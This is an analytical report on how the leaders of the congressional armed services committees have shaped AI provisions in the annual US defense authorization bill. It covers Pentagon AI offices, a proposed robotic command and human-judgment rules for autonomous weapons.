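# How the leaders of the US armed services committees have treated AI in the annual defense bill

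## The defense bill, the two committees and their six leaders

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the United States Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The act sets the Pentagon's powers and recommends spending levels, but separate appropriations laws supply the money. Each act is named for the fiscal year it covers, so the bill Congress worked on during 2026 is the FY2027 NDAA, which covers the year starting October 1, 2026. Congress had passed an NDAA for 65 straight years, according to *Lame-Duck Congress Returns to Face a Shutdown Deadline and Hegseth Impeachment* (Rosenberg, 2026). This record makes the bill attractive to members who want a law on military AI, since most stand-alone bills never get a floor vote.

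The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) and the House Armed Services Committee (HASC) write the NDAA. Each committee's chair comes from the majority party in its chamber, and its ranking member is the most senior committee member from the minority party.

AI became a regular subject of the bill with the FY2019 act, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that reported in 2021. The committees' leaders have since faced three questions: who should run AI inside the Pentagon, how much human judgment a weapon must allow, and who may limit the commercial AI that the military uses.

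### Who held the four posts

Apart from Senator John McCain, who died in 2018, six people have held the four posts since 2017. They are Senators Jim Inhofe, Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, and Representatives Mac Thornberry, Adam Smith and Mike Rogers. Reed and Smith are Democrats and the other four are Republicans.

| Years | Bills written | SASC chair | SASC ranking member | HASC chair | HASC ranking member |
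|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | FY2018, FY2019 | McCain; Inhofe from September 2018 | Reed | Thornberry | Smith |
| 2019–2020 | FY2020, FY2021 | Inhofe | Reed | Smith | Thornberry |
| 2021–2022 | FY2022, FY2023 | Reed (from February 2021) | Inhofe | Smith | Rogers |
| 2023–2024 | FY2024, FY2025 | Reed | Wicker | Rogers | Smith |
| 2025–2026 | FY2026, FY2027 | Wicker | Reed | Rogers | Smith |

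The first row needs explanation because Inhofe managed the FY2019 bill, which created the AI commission, before he became chair. McCain had brain cancer and left Washington in December 2017, but he kept the title of chair. Inhofe, the next most senior Republican on the committee, ran the Senate's work on the bill in his place, from the committee's amendments through the talks with the House. The act, named for McCain, became law on August 13, 2018. McCain died twelve days later, and Inhofe formally became chair in September.

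Reed and Smith have each been chair or ranking member of their committees for the whole period and have the longest records. Thornberry left Congress in January 2021, two months before the AI commission published its final report. Inhofe left in January 2023.

### How a year's bill becomes law

Work on the bill starts with the president's budget request and hearings. The chair then proposes a draft, called the chairman's mark, for the committee to amend. This is the chair's easiest chance to put AI text in the bill, because anything in the mark stays unless enough members vote to remove it. A ranking member doesn't control the mark and has to persuade the chair to include text. This often works because both usually want a bill that members of both parties can support. Subcommittees also contribute proposals. In HASC, AI falls mostly to the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and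 innovation.

Rogers's mark for FY2027 endorsed about $1.15 trillion for defense. On June 4, 2026, the committee worked through about 900 amendments in 14 hours and approved the bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Many Democratic amendments never got a vote on their merits because they were out of order, typically on grounds of jurisdiction. An AI amendment can fail this way without anyone on HASC taking a position on it, because other committees oversee commerce and technology companies in general.

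A committee can also overrule its chair. Representative Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to widen the military's right to repair its own equipment. Rogers opposed it, arguing that it would make companies choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon, but the committee adopted it by voice vote. Two other amendments passed by 29 to 27. One would restore Army base names that have no link to the Confederacy, and the other would write the name "Department of War" into law.

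SASC does most of this work behind closed doors, so it leaves far less of a spoken record. It voted 18 to 9 to send its own FY2027 bill to the Senate floor, according to its *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Wicker and Reed later filed the bill as S. 4784. *SASC Chairman Roger Wicker and Ranking Member Jack Reed Announce FY27 NDAA* lists the accompanying bill text, a summary and the committee's report language.

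Report language is the explanation that a committee publishes alongside its bill. Committees often use it to tell the Pentagon to brief them on a program or study a problem by a set date. It does not have the force of law, but officials mostly comply because the same committee will write next year's bill. A chair or ranking member can easily raise an AI issue this way, because a paragraph in the report needs no separate floor vote and can include a demand that lacked the support to go into the bill.

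In the House, the Rules Committee, which in practice answers to the Speaker, decides which amendments get a floor vote. The HASC chair can group uncontroversial amendments into packages that pass together. In the Senate, members must first agree to take up the bill, which requires 60 votes if some senators resist. The SASC chair and ranking member then manage the debate and assemble a similar package of amendments, but any senator can object to an item in it.

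On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 on the motion to go forward with the FY2027 bill, ten votes short of the 60 needed. Democrats blocked the bill over President Trump's war with Iran, which had begun in February. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the bill "a referendum on the Iran war", according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) gave the same reason for the block.

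The House passed its version eight days later, by 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, described a mostly party-line vote on a measure that both parties had usually supported. Smith said that day that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". The House's rule for the debate also attached the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill that had stalled in the Senate, to the NDAA before the defense bill was sent there. Several House Republicans had already held up the NDAA on June 30 because they wanted stronger action on the voting bill and expected the Senate to detach it.

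Members decided the fate of the bill, including its AI sections, based on a war and an election law. AI had no visible part in their decisions.

### The negotiation, and where the FY2027 bill stands

Negotiators combine the House and Senate versions into a single compromise text. A formal conference committee used to do this. In recent years the four leaders and their staffs have mostly settled the text in private, and both chambers have then voted on it with little or no chance to amend it. The four leaders have the most power over AI provisions at this stage. They can drop a section that a whole chamber has passed, soften a ban into a reporting requirement, or add something that neither chamber voted on.

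The House passed its version of the FY2026 bill in September 2025 and the Senate passed its own by 77 to 20 in October, ExecutiveGov reported. The two committees then began negotiating. The compromise text came out on December 7, a few days late, because the chambers were still settling important provisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). It ran to 3,086 pages. The House had followed the Pentagon's request for total spending, the Senate had added $32 billion to it, and the compromise added about $8 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Defense Spending Tops $900 Billion in Compromise 2026 NDAA* (2025).

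Policy text is harder to split that way. The House's FY2026 bill contained a provision on Army base names much like the one HASC adopted again in 2026, but Roll Call notes that the final act omitted it. An AI provision can be dropped at the same stage, and when that happens the public usually cannot tell which of the four wanted it removed.

The FY2027 bill does not appear to have got that far. In mid-October 2026, the think-tank analysts Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House-passed bill with the SASC bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The full Senate had not passed a version, and senators outside the committee had not had a chance to amend the text on the floor. Lobbying had by then shifted to the people who would negotiate between the chambers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year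 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to Wicker, Rogers, Reed and Smith.

On November 30, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, listed the defense bill among Congress's unfinished work, with a December 11 deadline for funding the government. A week later, the Senate was preparing one large year-end package to keep the government open that might include the defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune argued that there was no time left to pass the bills separately, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a standalone funding bill, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called the package "a mess".

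Thune said the package contained bills that the committees had agreed on across parties and chambers. That may mean the four leaders have a deal on the NDAA, but he was speaking of the package in general, and public reporting up to December 7 mentioned no published compromise text. Until one appears, the AI sections of the FY2027 bill are proposals in two competing versions. If Congress adjourns in early January without passing a bill, both versions expire and the new Congress must start again.

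### What counts as a leader's position

So many people shape the NDAA that a section of it is poor evidence of what any one leader thinks. HASC's FY2027 bill left committee with right-to-repair language that Rogers had argued against. It also left with the "Department of War" name. When the amendment's sponsor said the name would send a message to America's adversaries, Smith replied, "I wish our adversaries were that stupid." An AI provision can likewise get into a bill over the objection of a chair or ranking member. It can also get in through a trade, when a leader accepts a section he dislikes to get one he wants, and the printed text doesn't record the trade. A provision's presence in committee text does show that a majority was willing to accept it, or at least that nobody thought it worth opposing.

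A bill that a leader introduces himself is much better evidence of his views, because he chose the subject and put his name to the wording. Reed did this in 2026 when he and Senator Chris Coons introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act. The leader may still see such a bill as a starting point for negotiation. The NDAA is an exception because a chair files it on the committee's behalf, so Wicker's name on S. 4784 is weak evidence of his opinion of any particular section.

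A signed letter commits each signer to its contents, although a letter with several signers tends to include only what all of them could accept. Remarks at a hearing are a leader's own words, sometimes unscripted, and can show what worries him. But a question is weaker evidence than a statement, because a senator who presses a general on whether an AI system is reliable may only want the answer on the record.

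Joint press releases need the most careful reading, because a shared statement doesn't show what each leader thinks. When negotiators settled the FY2026 bill, the committees' leaders announced a "bipartisan, bicameral agreement" in one such statement, which MeriTalk quoted. The release on SASC's FY2027 vote is more useful because it has separate paragraphs from Wicker and Reed. Wicker praised the bill's "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, low-cost munitions, and cyber operations", which is too general to show which of the AI sections he cares about. Reed wrote about oversight and about making the defense secretary answer to Congress, called the committee's vote "a necessary step in a multi-step process", and did not mention AI.

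Votes also vary in how much they show. A recorded vote on a single AI amendment is good evidence of a member's position on it, but a vote on the whole bill is almost none, because the member is also voting on pay, ships, bases and the budget. Smith voted for H.R. 8800 in committee with the "Department of War" name in it. In a statement that House Armed Services Committee Democrats published afterwards, he praised the bill's acquisition reforms and its protection of collective bargaining, and objected to the size of the administration's defense budget. Neither that vote nor his July remarks about the Iran war show whether he supports or opposes any particular AI section.

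### Who is due to lead in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline*). Democrats will therefore replace the Republican chairs of both committees.

In the House, the likely successor is Smith, who chaired the committee from 2019 to 2022. The day after the election, Sampson (2026), in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*, reported his bid to reclaim the post. Two days later, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, wrote of a "presumed HASC chair" who wanted a $1 trillion cap on defense spending.

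Smith set out his plans on November 4 in *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026). He puts oversight first, calling for more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials and a revived subcommittee on oversight and investigations. The subjects he wants to investigate include the Iran war, the military strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, the use of troops in American cities, and "sweetheart deals" with favored companies. He also wants a defense budget of no more than $1 trillion, continued acquisition reform, and cheaper weapons that draw on the lessons of recent conflicts.

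AI is not on the list. The omission suggests that Smith did not see it as a leading theme for the new majority that week, but it is hard to infer more from a one-page statement issued the day after an election. Some items on the list could still lead to AI. An inquiry into Pentagon contracts, for example, might well reach the companies that sell AI models to the military, though he did not say so.

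House Republicans limit a member to three consecutive two-year terms as chair or ranking member of a committee, counting time in both roles together. Rogers became ranking member in January 2021, so his third term ends with the current Congress. Thornberry reached the same limit in January 2021, after four years as chair and two as ranking member. The party can waive the rule and has done so for leaders of other committees. Without a waiver, HASC will have a new senior Republican in 2027.

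On SASC, the ranking member usually becomes chair when his party wins the Senate. Reed would then return as chair, the post he held until January 2025, once Senate Democrats settle their committee assignments. Senate Republican rules allow Wicker to return as ranking member, because his two years in that post and two as chair are within their six-year limit.

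## Who should run AI in the Pentagon

Whoever chairs the two committees in January will inherit a dispute, begun in 2018, over who controls military AI. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force (the services) recruit, train and equip forces. The combatant commands, each led by a four-star officer, use those forces in a region such as Europe or for a function such as cyber operations. The secretary of defense's civilian staff sets policy for all of them. Any of these organizations can start an AI program.

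Congress has considered three kinds of central body. A coordinating office writes plans and standards and tries to persuade the services to follow them, but the services keep control of the money. An office with its own authority to buy can sign contracts without waiting for a service. A combatant command has troops and equipment assigned to it and can direct their use. The committees started with coordination in the FY2019 act and added some authority to buy two years later. In 2026 SASC proposed a command, though only for drones and other robotic systems.

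### From coordinating to buying, 2018–2022

Section 238 of the FY2019 act required the secretary of defense to name, within a year, a senior official with principal responsibility for coordinating work on AI and machine learning. The official was to write a strategic plan and speed up the move of AI from research to use in the field. The section encouraged the official to use the Pentagon's existing flexible purchasing rules but included no separate authority to sign contracts.

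In June 2018, weeks before the act became law, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Pentagon's own AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). It reported to the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks and computing. Its first director was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who is not related to the deputy secretary.

Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congressional committee leaders chose 12 of its 15 members, with the chair and ranking member of each armed services committee picking one apiece. The idea came from Representative Elise Stefanik, then chair of a HASC subcommittee, who had introduced it as a separate bill in March 2018. Thornberry, Smith, Inhofe and Reed accepted both sections in the final text, but that doesn't show what any of them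 thought about a central AI office.

Thornberry, the HASC chair who helped pass section 238, seems to have been wary of central offices in general and to have thought the Pentagon's were too big. In April 2018 he proposed closing seven of the Pentagon's support agencies, including the one that runs its communications networks, and cutting the cost of shared functions by a quarter. He later scaled back the plan, which was not about AI.

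In 2020 the commission recommended that JAIC report directly to the secretary. The FY2021 act, which Congress named after the retiring Thornberry and passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, moved the center from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, one level below what the commission wanted. The deputy secretary runs the department from day to day and settles budget disputes among the services. Section 808 also gave JAIC's director an acquisition staff and authority to award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. As first written, the authority was to end in October 2025. The sum was tiny in an act that authorized about $740 billion, but the center could now buy a product without first finding a service willing to buy it.

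The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. It warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and treated China as the main competitor. It wanted the military to be ready to use AI throughout its operations by 2025. The commission then closed, as the law that created it required.

In a joint 2020 article, Inhofe and Reed argued that the military balance with China was getting worse and called for a Pacific Deterrence Initiative. The article was mainly about forces, bases and logistics in the Pacific, and it does not show which Pentagon office they wanted to run AI.

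The next reorganization came from the Pentagon. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which in 2022 absorbed JAIC, the chief data officer's staff and a team of software engineers called the Defense Digital Service. Its head reported to Hicks. In August 2025, her successor, Steve Feinberg, had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, ending a direct line to the deputy secretary that had lasted less than five years.

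### Two new coordinating bodies in the FY2026 act

The FY2026 act, which became law on December 18, 2025, had nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's act, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). Two of the measures set up bodies to coordinate AI work, and neither body can buy anything.

Section 1533 gave the secretary until June 1, 2026 to form a team from several offices, led by the CDAO's chief, to decide how the Pentagon should assess the AI models it uses. The team has until June 1, 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing models, including their performance, testing and security. The department must then use the framework to assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. Without a shared framework, each service can test a model in its own way and has little reason to trust another service's results.

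Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a panel of senior leaders who would study the military implications of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members are the services' second-ranking officers, several under secretaries and the CDAO's chief. They must study where the technology is heading and what China and other adversaries are doing with it, and propose a policy for adopting and controlling it. Their report is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

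By early December 2026, neither body had reached the deadline for its main task. The steering committee's report should arrive in the first weeks of the new Democratic majority.

### The proposed robotic command

Accounts of the Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 bill differed on whether it would create a new command for drones or only allow one. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* treated the command as a requirement. DefenseScoop wrote in *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) that the bill "gives the green light" for it. The committee's summary used the word "permitting". The first reports came out on June 11, four days before Wicker filed the bill.

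Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) gives the president the option to create a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). The wording is "may establish", whereas the six preceding sections use "shall establish" for the regional commands, such as those for Africa and Europe. Most of the rest of section 917 applies only "If RASCOM is established".

A president can already create a combatant command without new legislation, as Trump did when he brought back Space Command in 2019, so Section 917 matters more for the powers it would give the command. The command would get its own category in the Pentagon's budget plans, as Special Operations Command already has. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to form a component under it, with career paths and promotion tracks for people who work on robotic systems.

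The secretary could also let its commander buy equipment. Contracts for experiments, prototypes and first fielding could not exceed $20 million each. That limit would not apply to equipment already in a service's catalog with agreed prices. JAIC's $75 million limit applied to a whole year's new contracts, and section 917 sets no such annual limit.

The commander would also be mainly responsible for operational testing of robotic systems, including deciding whether they work well enough for combat. The Pentagon's independent testing director would keep oversight of the programs on his own list, usually the largest ones. For smaller programs, the officer who buys a prototype could also decide whether it works. This would save time, but it would remove an outside check on systems that a new command would be eager to field.

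The command would cover unmanned aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles, along with the AI that controls them. Section 917 excludes space systems, autonomous cyber tools and nuclear command and control. The command also would not cover most of the Pentagon's other uses of AI, in planning, logistics, intelligence analysis and office work, so it would not replace the CDAO.

Congressional officials told reporters that the idea for a new command drew on Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, created in 2024, and Russia's equivalent, created in 2025. They also cited Replicator, a Pentagon program that tried to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems within two years. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that committee members considered creating a new military service, or leaving the work to the existing services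 and commands, before they settled on a new command. One official called it a "very long, very spirited and very useful debate". The officials spoke anonymously, so their account is evidence of the committee's reasoning but not of Wicker's or Reed's. Wicker's remarks quoted in Breaking Defense were about rebuilding American industry, and Reed's statement on the bill did not mention AI.

The Pentagon seems to have been moving in the same direction. In late 2025 it set up an autonomous warfare group with $225 million, and it requested $54.6 billion for the group for FY2027, more than the whole Marine Corps request. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reported that internal documents showed a plan to turn the group into a combatant command. Much of the requested money appears to depend on a separate budget bill, which SASC did not include in its NDAA. A command created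 under section 917 could therefore start with broad powers but far less money than its planners expected.

Under the more modest Section 921, the Navy and the Air Force would each have 180 days to plan how to put most of their smaller unmanned systems under one accountable official. A joint working group would look for duplication among the services and report within 270 days. These requirements would push the services toward central control of drones even if the president decided not to create the command.

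### A new boss for the AI chief

SASC would also have the CDAO's chief report directly to a new Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, a post created by Section 905. This official would set policy and investment priorities for AI across the department, and would also be chief information officer and the secretary's main adviser on cyber operations.

The change would partly undo the FY2021 act, which moved JAIC from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary. Section 905 would put JAIC's successor back under the chief information officer, whose job would be raised to the rank of under secretary. One argument for the move is that AI models depend on networks, data and computing that the same official would control. But an under secretary who also has to deal with cyberattacks and aging networks may have little time for AI.

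Section 905 would take effect on January 20, 2029, when the next presidential term begins. Unlike Section 904, which reorganizes other senior posts on the same date, it does not let the secretary act earlier. The Pentagon would have until January 31, 2028 to send Congress an organization chart and any changes it recommends. Trump's Pentagon would therefore plan the new office for the next administration to run.

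Two other SASC sections deal with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Section 1641 would have the Pentagon build a department-wide "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed", and section 1642 would require common security standards for them. These sections also rely on central coordination, but with more practical control over the services, because a service would have to meet the shared standards to run its agents on shared systems.

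The House Armed Services Committee has its own proposal for speeding up AI deployment. Its cyber and innovation subcommittee's proposals for FY2027 include section 1512, titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". The title suggests a procedure for getting new models into use rather than another office. Companies now release new AI models every few months, so a military service that takes a year to approve a model may get one that its developer has already replaced.

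All these FY2027 sections were still proposals in early December. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, noted in September that the Senate might enter negotiations with only the committee's bill. In that case, section 917 could become law without the full Senate having a chance to amend it.

### The case for central control

The argument for a strong central body assumes that the United States is adopting military technology too slowly. The committees' current leaders largely agree. Roll Call reported that when the FY2026 compromise came out, Rogers said its changes to purchasing would spare troops from "waiting up to a decade" for tools while adversaries field new technology in months. He was talking about military purchasing in general, not AI. Wicker gave a similar reason in 2026. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's announcement of the vote on the bill,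 he described an "axis of aggressors" and said that "the character of warfare is changing rapidly". The preface to the committee's summary puts China first among those adversaries.

Both chairs had backed these views with bills of their own. Wicker introduced the FoRGED Act in December 2024 to remove old purchasing rules. In 2025 Rogers introduced the SPEED Act with Smith, so Smith has also publicly supported faster purchasing. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) says the FY2026 NDAA "was anchored by" the SPEED Act. Reed joined the leaders' statement that year, which MeriTalk quoted as promising "cutting red tape, accelerating decision-making".

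Wanting speed does not settle who should run AI, however. The FY2026 reforms mostly tried to speed up purchasing by giving more freedom to managers inside the services, each responsible for a group of related programs. A central AI office could slow these managers down if they needed its approval. So the case for a central office also depends on the premise that the services will not do the job well on their own.

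The evidence for centralization is mixed. Services can buy drones that don't work together, or put off buying cheap ones to protect the budget for piloted aircraft. A SASC staffer told Breaking Defense that members had seen warfare changing so fast that "we need some measure of centralization here". Replicator led the staff to think that buying large numbers of drones was not enough, because someone also had to organize and train units to use them. But Ukraine is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it reorganized its forces during an invasion, around weapons it was already using every day. The American services are still working out how robotic systems would fit with their crewed ships and aircraft.

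A third premise is that a central office can't get results by coordinating alone. Congress seems to have accepted this by 2021, when it gave JAIC a budget for contracts and put it under a more senior official. An office that only writes standards depends on the services to carry them out, and a service that disagrees can delay. The objection to giving a central office buying power is that it leads to duplication. If the central office buys a drone and the Navy buys a different one for the same job, the Pentagon has to train crews and stock parts for both. Section 917 reduces this risk by letting the command buy from the services' own catalogs, but it also lets the command buy prototypes of its own.

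The last premise is that the gain in speed would outweigh the drawbacks of another headquarters. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), addressed to Wicker and Reed, disputes this. The association, which lobbies for the Air Force and Space Force, argued that a separate command would slow the development of unmanned systems by cutting them off from the people who design crewed aircraft, submarines and armored vehicles. The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who wrote that warfare should be organized around objectives, "not platforms, weapons, or categories of hardware". He also warned of confusion in combat if one commander ran a battle and another ran the drones in it.

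The bill partly addresses that second complaint. The robotic command could not control operations in another commander's area unless that commander handed over control or the secretary ordered it. Its units in each region would work under the regional commander. But the robotic command would still pay for those units, train them and write their doctrine, so a regional commander who wanted different drones or training would have to ask another four-star officer. The association's point about development is harder to answer, because section 917 does not require the command to design its systems jointly with the services' crewed ones.

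The association also has an interest in the outcome, since the Air Force would lose some control over its drones, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Thornberry had no stake in the Air Force's drones, and his 2018 attempt to close support agencies came from a similar worry that the Pentagon's central offices had grown too large.

One SASC staffer suggested that the command need not be permanent, telling Breaking Defense that it would help "transition the force generation of unmanned systems to services sometime in the future". Section 917 would require annual reports on the command for several years, but it contains no end date for the command and no procedure for handing its work back to the services.

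## How much human judgment a weapon must leave room for

The proposed robotic command would buy and train with weapons that can pick their own targets. No American statute sets how much control a person must keep over such a weapon. The Pentagon sets the rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive mainly covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

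### Approval, supervision and "appropriate" judgment

Under the strictest form of human control, a person approves each strike. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, looks at a target and decides whether to fire. A looser form lets the weapon choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships' guns can defend against missiles this way, and the sailor on watch may have only seconds to step in.

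Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike or supervise the weapon constantly, and the judgment can come well before the strike. Suppose a commander knows what a weapon can recognize and sends it for two hours to a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The commander may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation and that the standard does not mean manual control.

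The directive requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

Some members of Congress want a stricter rule. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a House bill, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the military means to kill with such a weapon. Because of the "or", oversight alone would satisfy the requirement.

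### Notices to Congress, FY2024 to FY2026

The NDAA's first steps were modest. Section 251 of the FY2024 act left the Pentagon free to change the directive but required the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change.

Section 1066 of the FY2025 act required a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1638 of the same act made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 contains no ban or penalty. The AI commission had recommended a similar public commitment in 2021.

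The FY2026 act added a rule that the Pentagon must notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. The rule was one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and many of the others were meant to speed up AI adoption.

All of these measures became law. Under them, the committees learn more about what the Pentagon approves, but the Pentagon still decides what to approve. Reed, Wicker, Rogers and Smith led the committees in all three years, and none appears to have explained the measures in public. Thornberry and Inhofe had left Congress before the first measure passed, and neither seems to have taken a public position on how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs.

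### The RAIDA Act

Reed took a position in June 2026, when he and Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA Act, S. 4707; U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would first make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Personnel would have to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently and keep a way to shut down any that behaved in unintended or illegal ways.

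The bill sorts weapons into Level 1, which pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2, which pose moderate to high risk. It calls these "appropriate levels of human judgment", although they measure the danger of a failure rather than what a person has to do. Coons and Reed (2026) wrote in their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that the levels scale human oversight to risk. The bill's text doesn't do that for weapons, because it requires the same reviews and tests at both levels.

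The reviews largely follow the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering would review a weapon before prototyping and again before fielding, and each approval would last three years. Among other things, the under secretary would have to verify that the weapon finishes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it stops or asks an operator for more input if it can't. The director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, would have to verify that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

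The bill bans using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which would write the directive's standard into law without defining "appropriate".

Ten categories are exempt from the policy and reviews. Most are familiar, such as mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and supervised defenses against incoming attacks. The unusual category covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary could exempt such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifying the two armed services committees and the two appropriations committees. An objection from any one of the four committees within 30 days would block the exemption.

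That would give Reed's own committee a veto over the most autonomous weapons, which may be unlawful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive's use of a legal power without passing a new law, and a single committee cannot pass a law by itself.

Reed gave his reasons for the bill in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). He argued that the military needs "every tactical and technical advantage", together with "sensible safeguards" and a framework that other countries could follow. He wanted international norms for areas "where full human control over the technology is essential", and called the bill "a practical first step". Full human control is a stricter standard than appropriate judgment, and Reed did not list the areas he had in mind. In 2024 he had already joined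 senators from both parties in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

The RAIDA Act has had no reported vote of its own, but most of its text went straight into the defense bill.

### What the Senate committee took

Coons and Reed introduced their bill on June 8, two days before SASC finished amending the NDAA, so they probably wrote it with the NDAA in mind. The committee's Republican majority accepted the bill's language into the committee's working draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). Kelly's own bill was the *Ultimate Human Responsibility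 in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The combined rules are in section 1647 of the Senate's FY2027 defense bill.

| Subject | RAIDA Act | Kelly's bill | SASC's section 1647 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Continuous and rigorous human oversight" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | "Appropriate human oversight" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Who clears a weapon for fielding | Under secretary for research and engineering | Testing director, for weapons able to attack unsupervised | The under secretary or anyone the defense secretary designates |
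| Weapon that nobody continuously monitors | Exempt if safer than alternatives and no defense committee objects in 30 days | Needs the testing director's certificate | No separate rule |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch | No rule | No AI decision to launch or detonate |
| Record of failures and near misses | None | Central repository, with briefings to Congress twice a year | Central repository, no required briefings |

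Kelly's most useful contribution was a list of design features. A weapon should let operators supervise and stop it, switch to manual control when jammed, give operators enough information to understand it, and keep records of how it chose its targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee copied the list, including its escape clauses. The features apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ones on supervision, stopping and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design".

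SASC also loosened the RAIDA Act by changing "continuous and rigorous" oversight to "appropriate" and by limiting the rules to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. The act had covered AI across the department. But SASC gave the risk levels some effect. A Level 2 weapon would have to pass every test on the list, and a Level 1 weapon only those relevant to its use. The committee also dropped a waiver that would have let the Pentagon put off updated legal reviews during a conflict.

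A separate provision, section 1653, would give the secretary 180 days to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. Exercises would have to check for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. The section would also require designs to follow Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could change that part of the rules by changing the directive.

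Reed and Coons got most of what they asked for. Wicker's view is harder to establish. As chair, he must at least have been willing to let the rules into the draft. The committee's announcement and The Washington Times (2026) both carried his general praise for the bill's "thoughtful approaches", but he does not appear to have discussed section 1647 itself.

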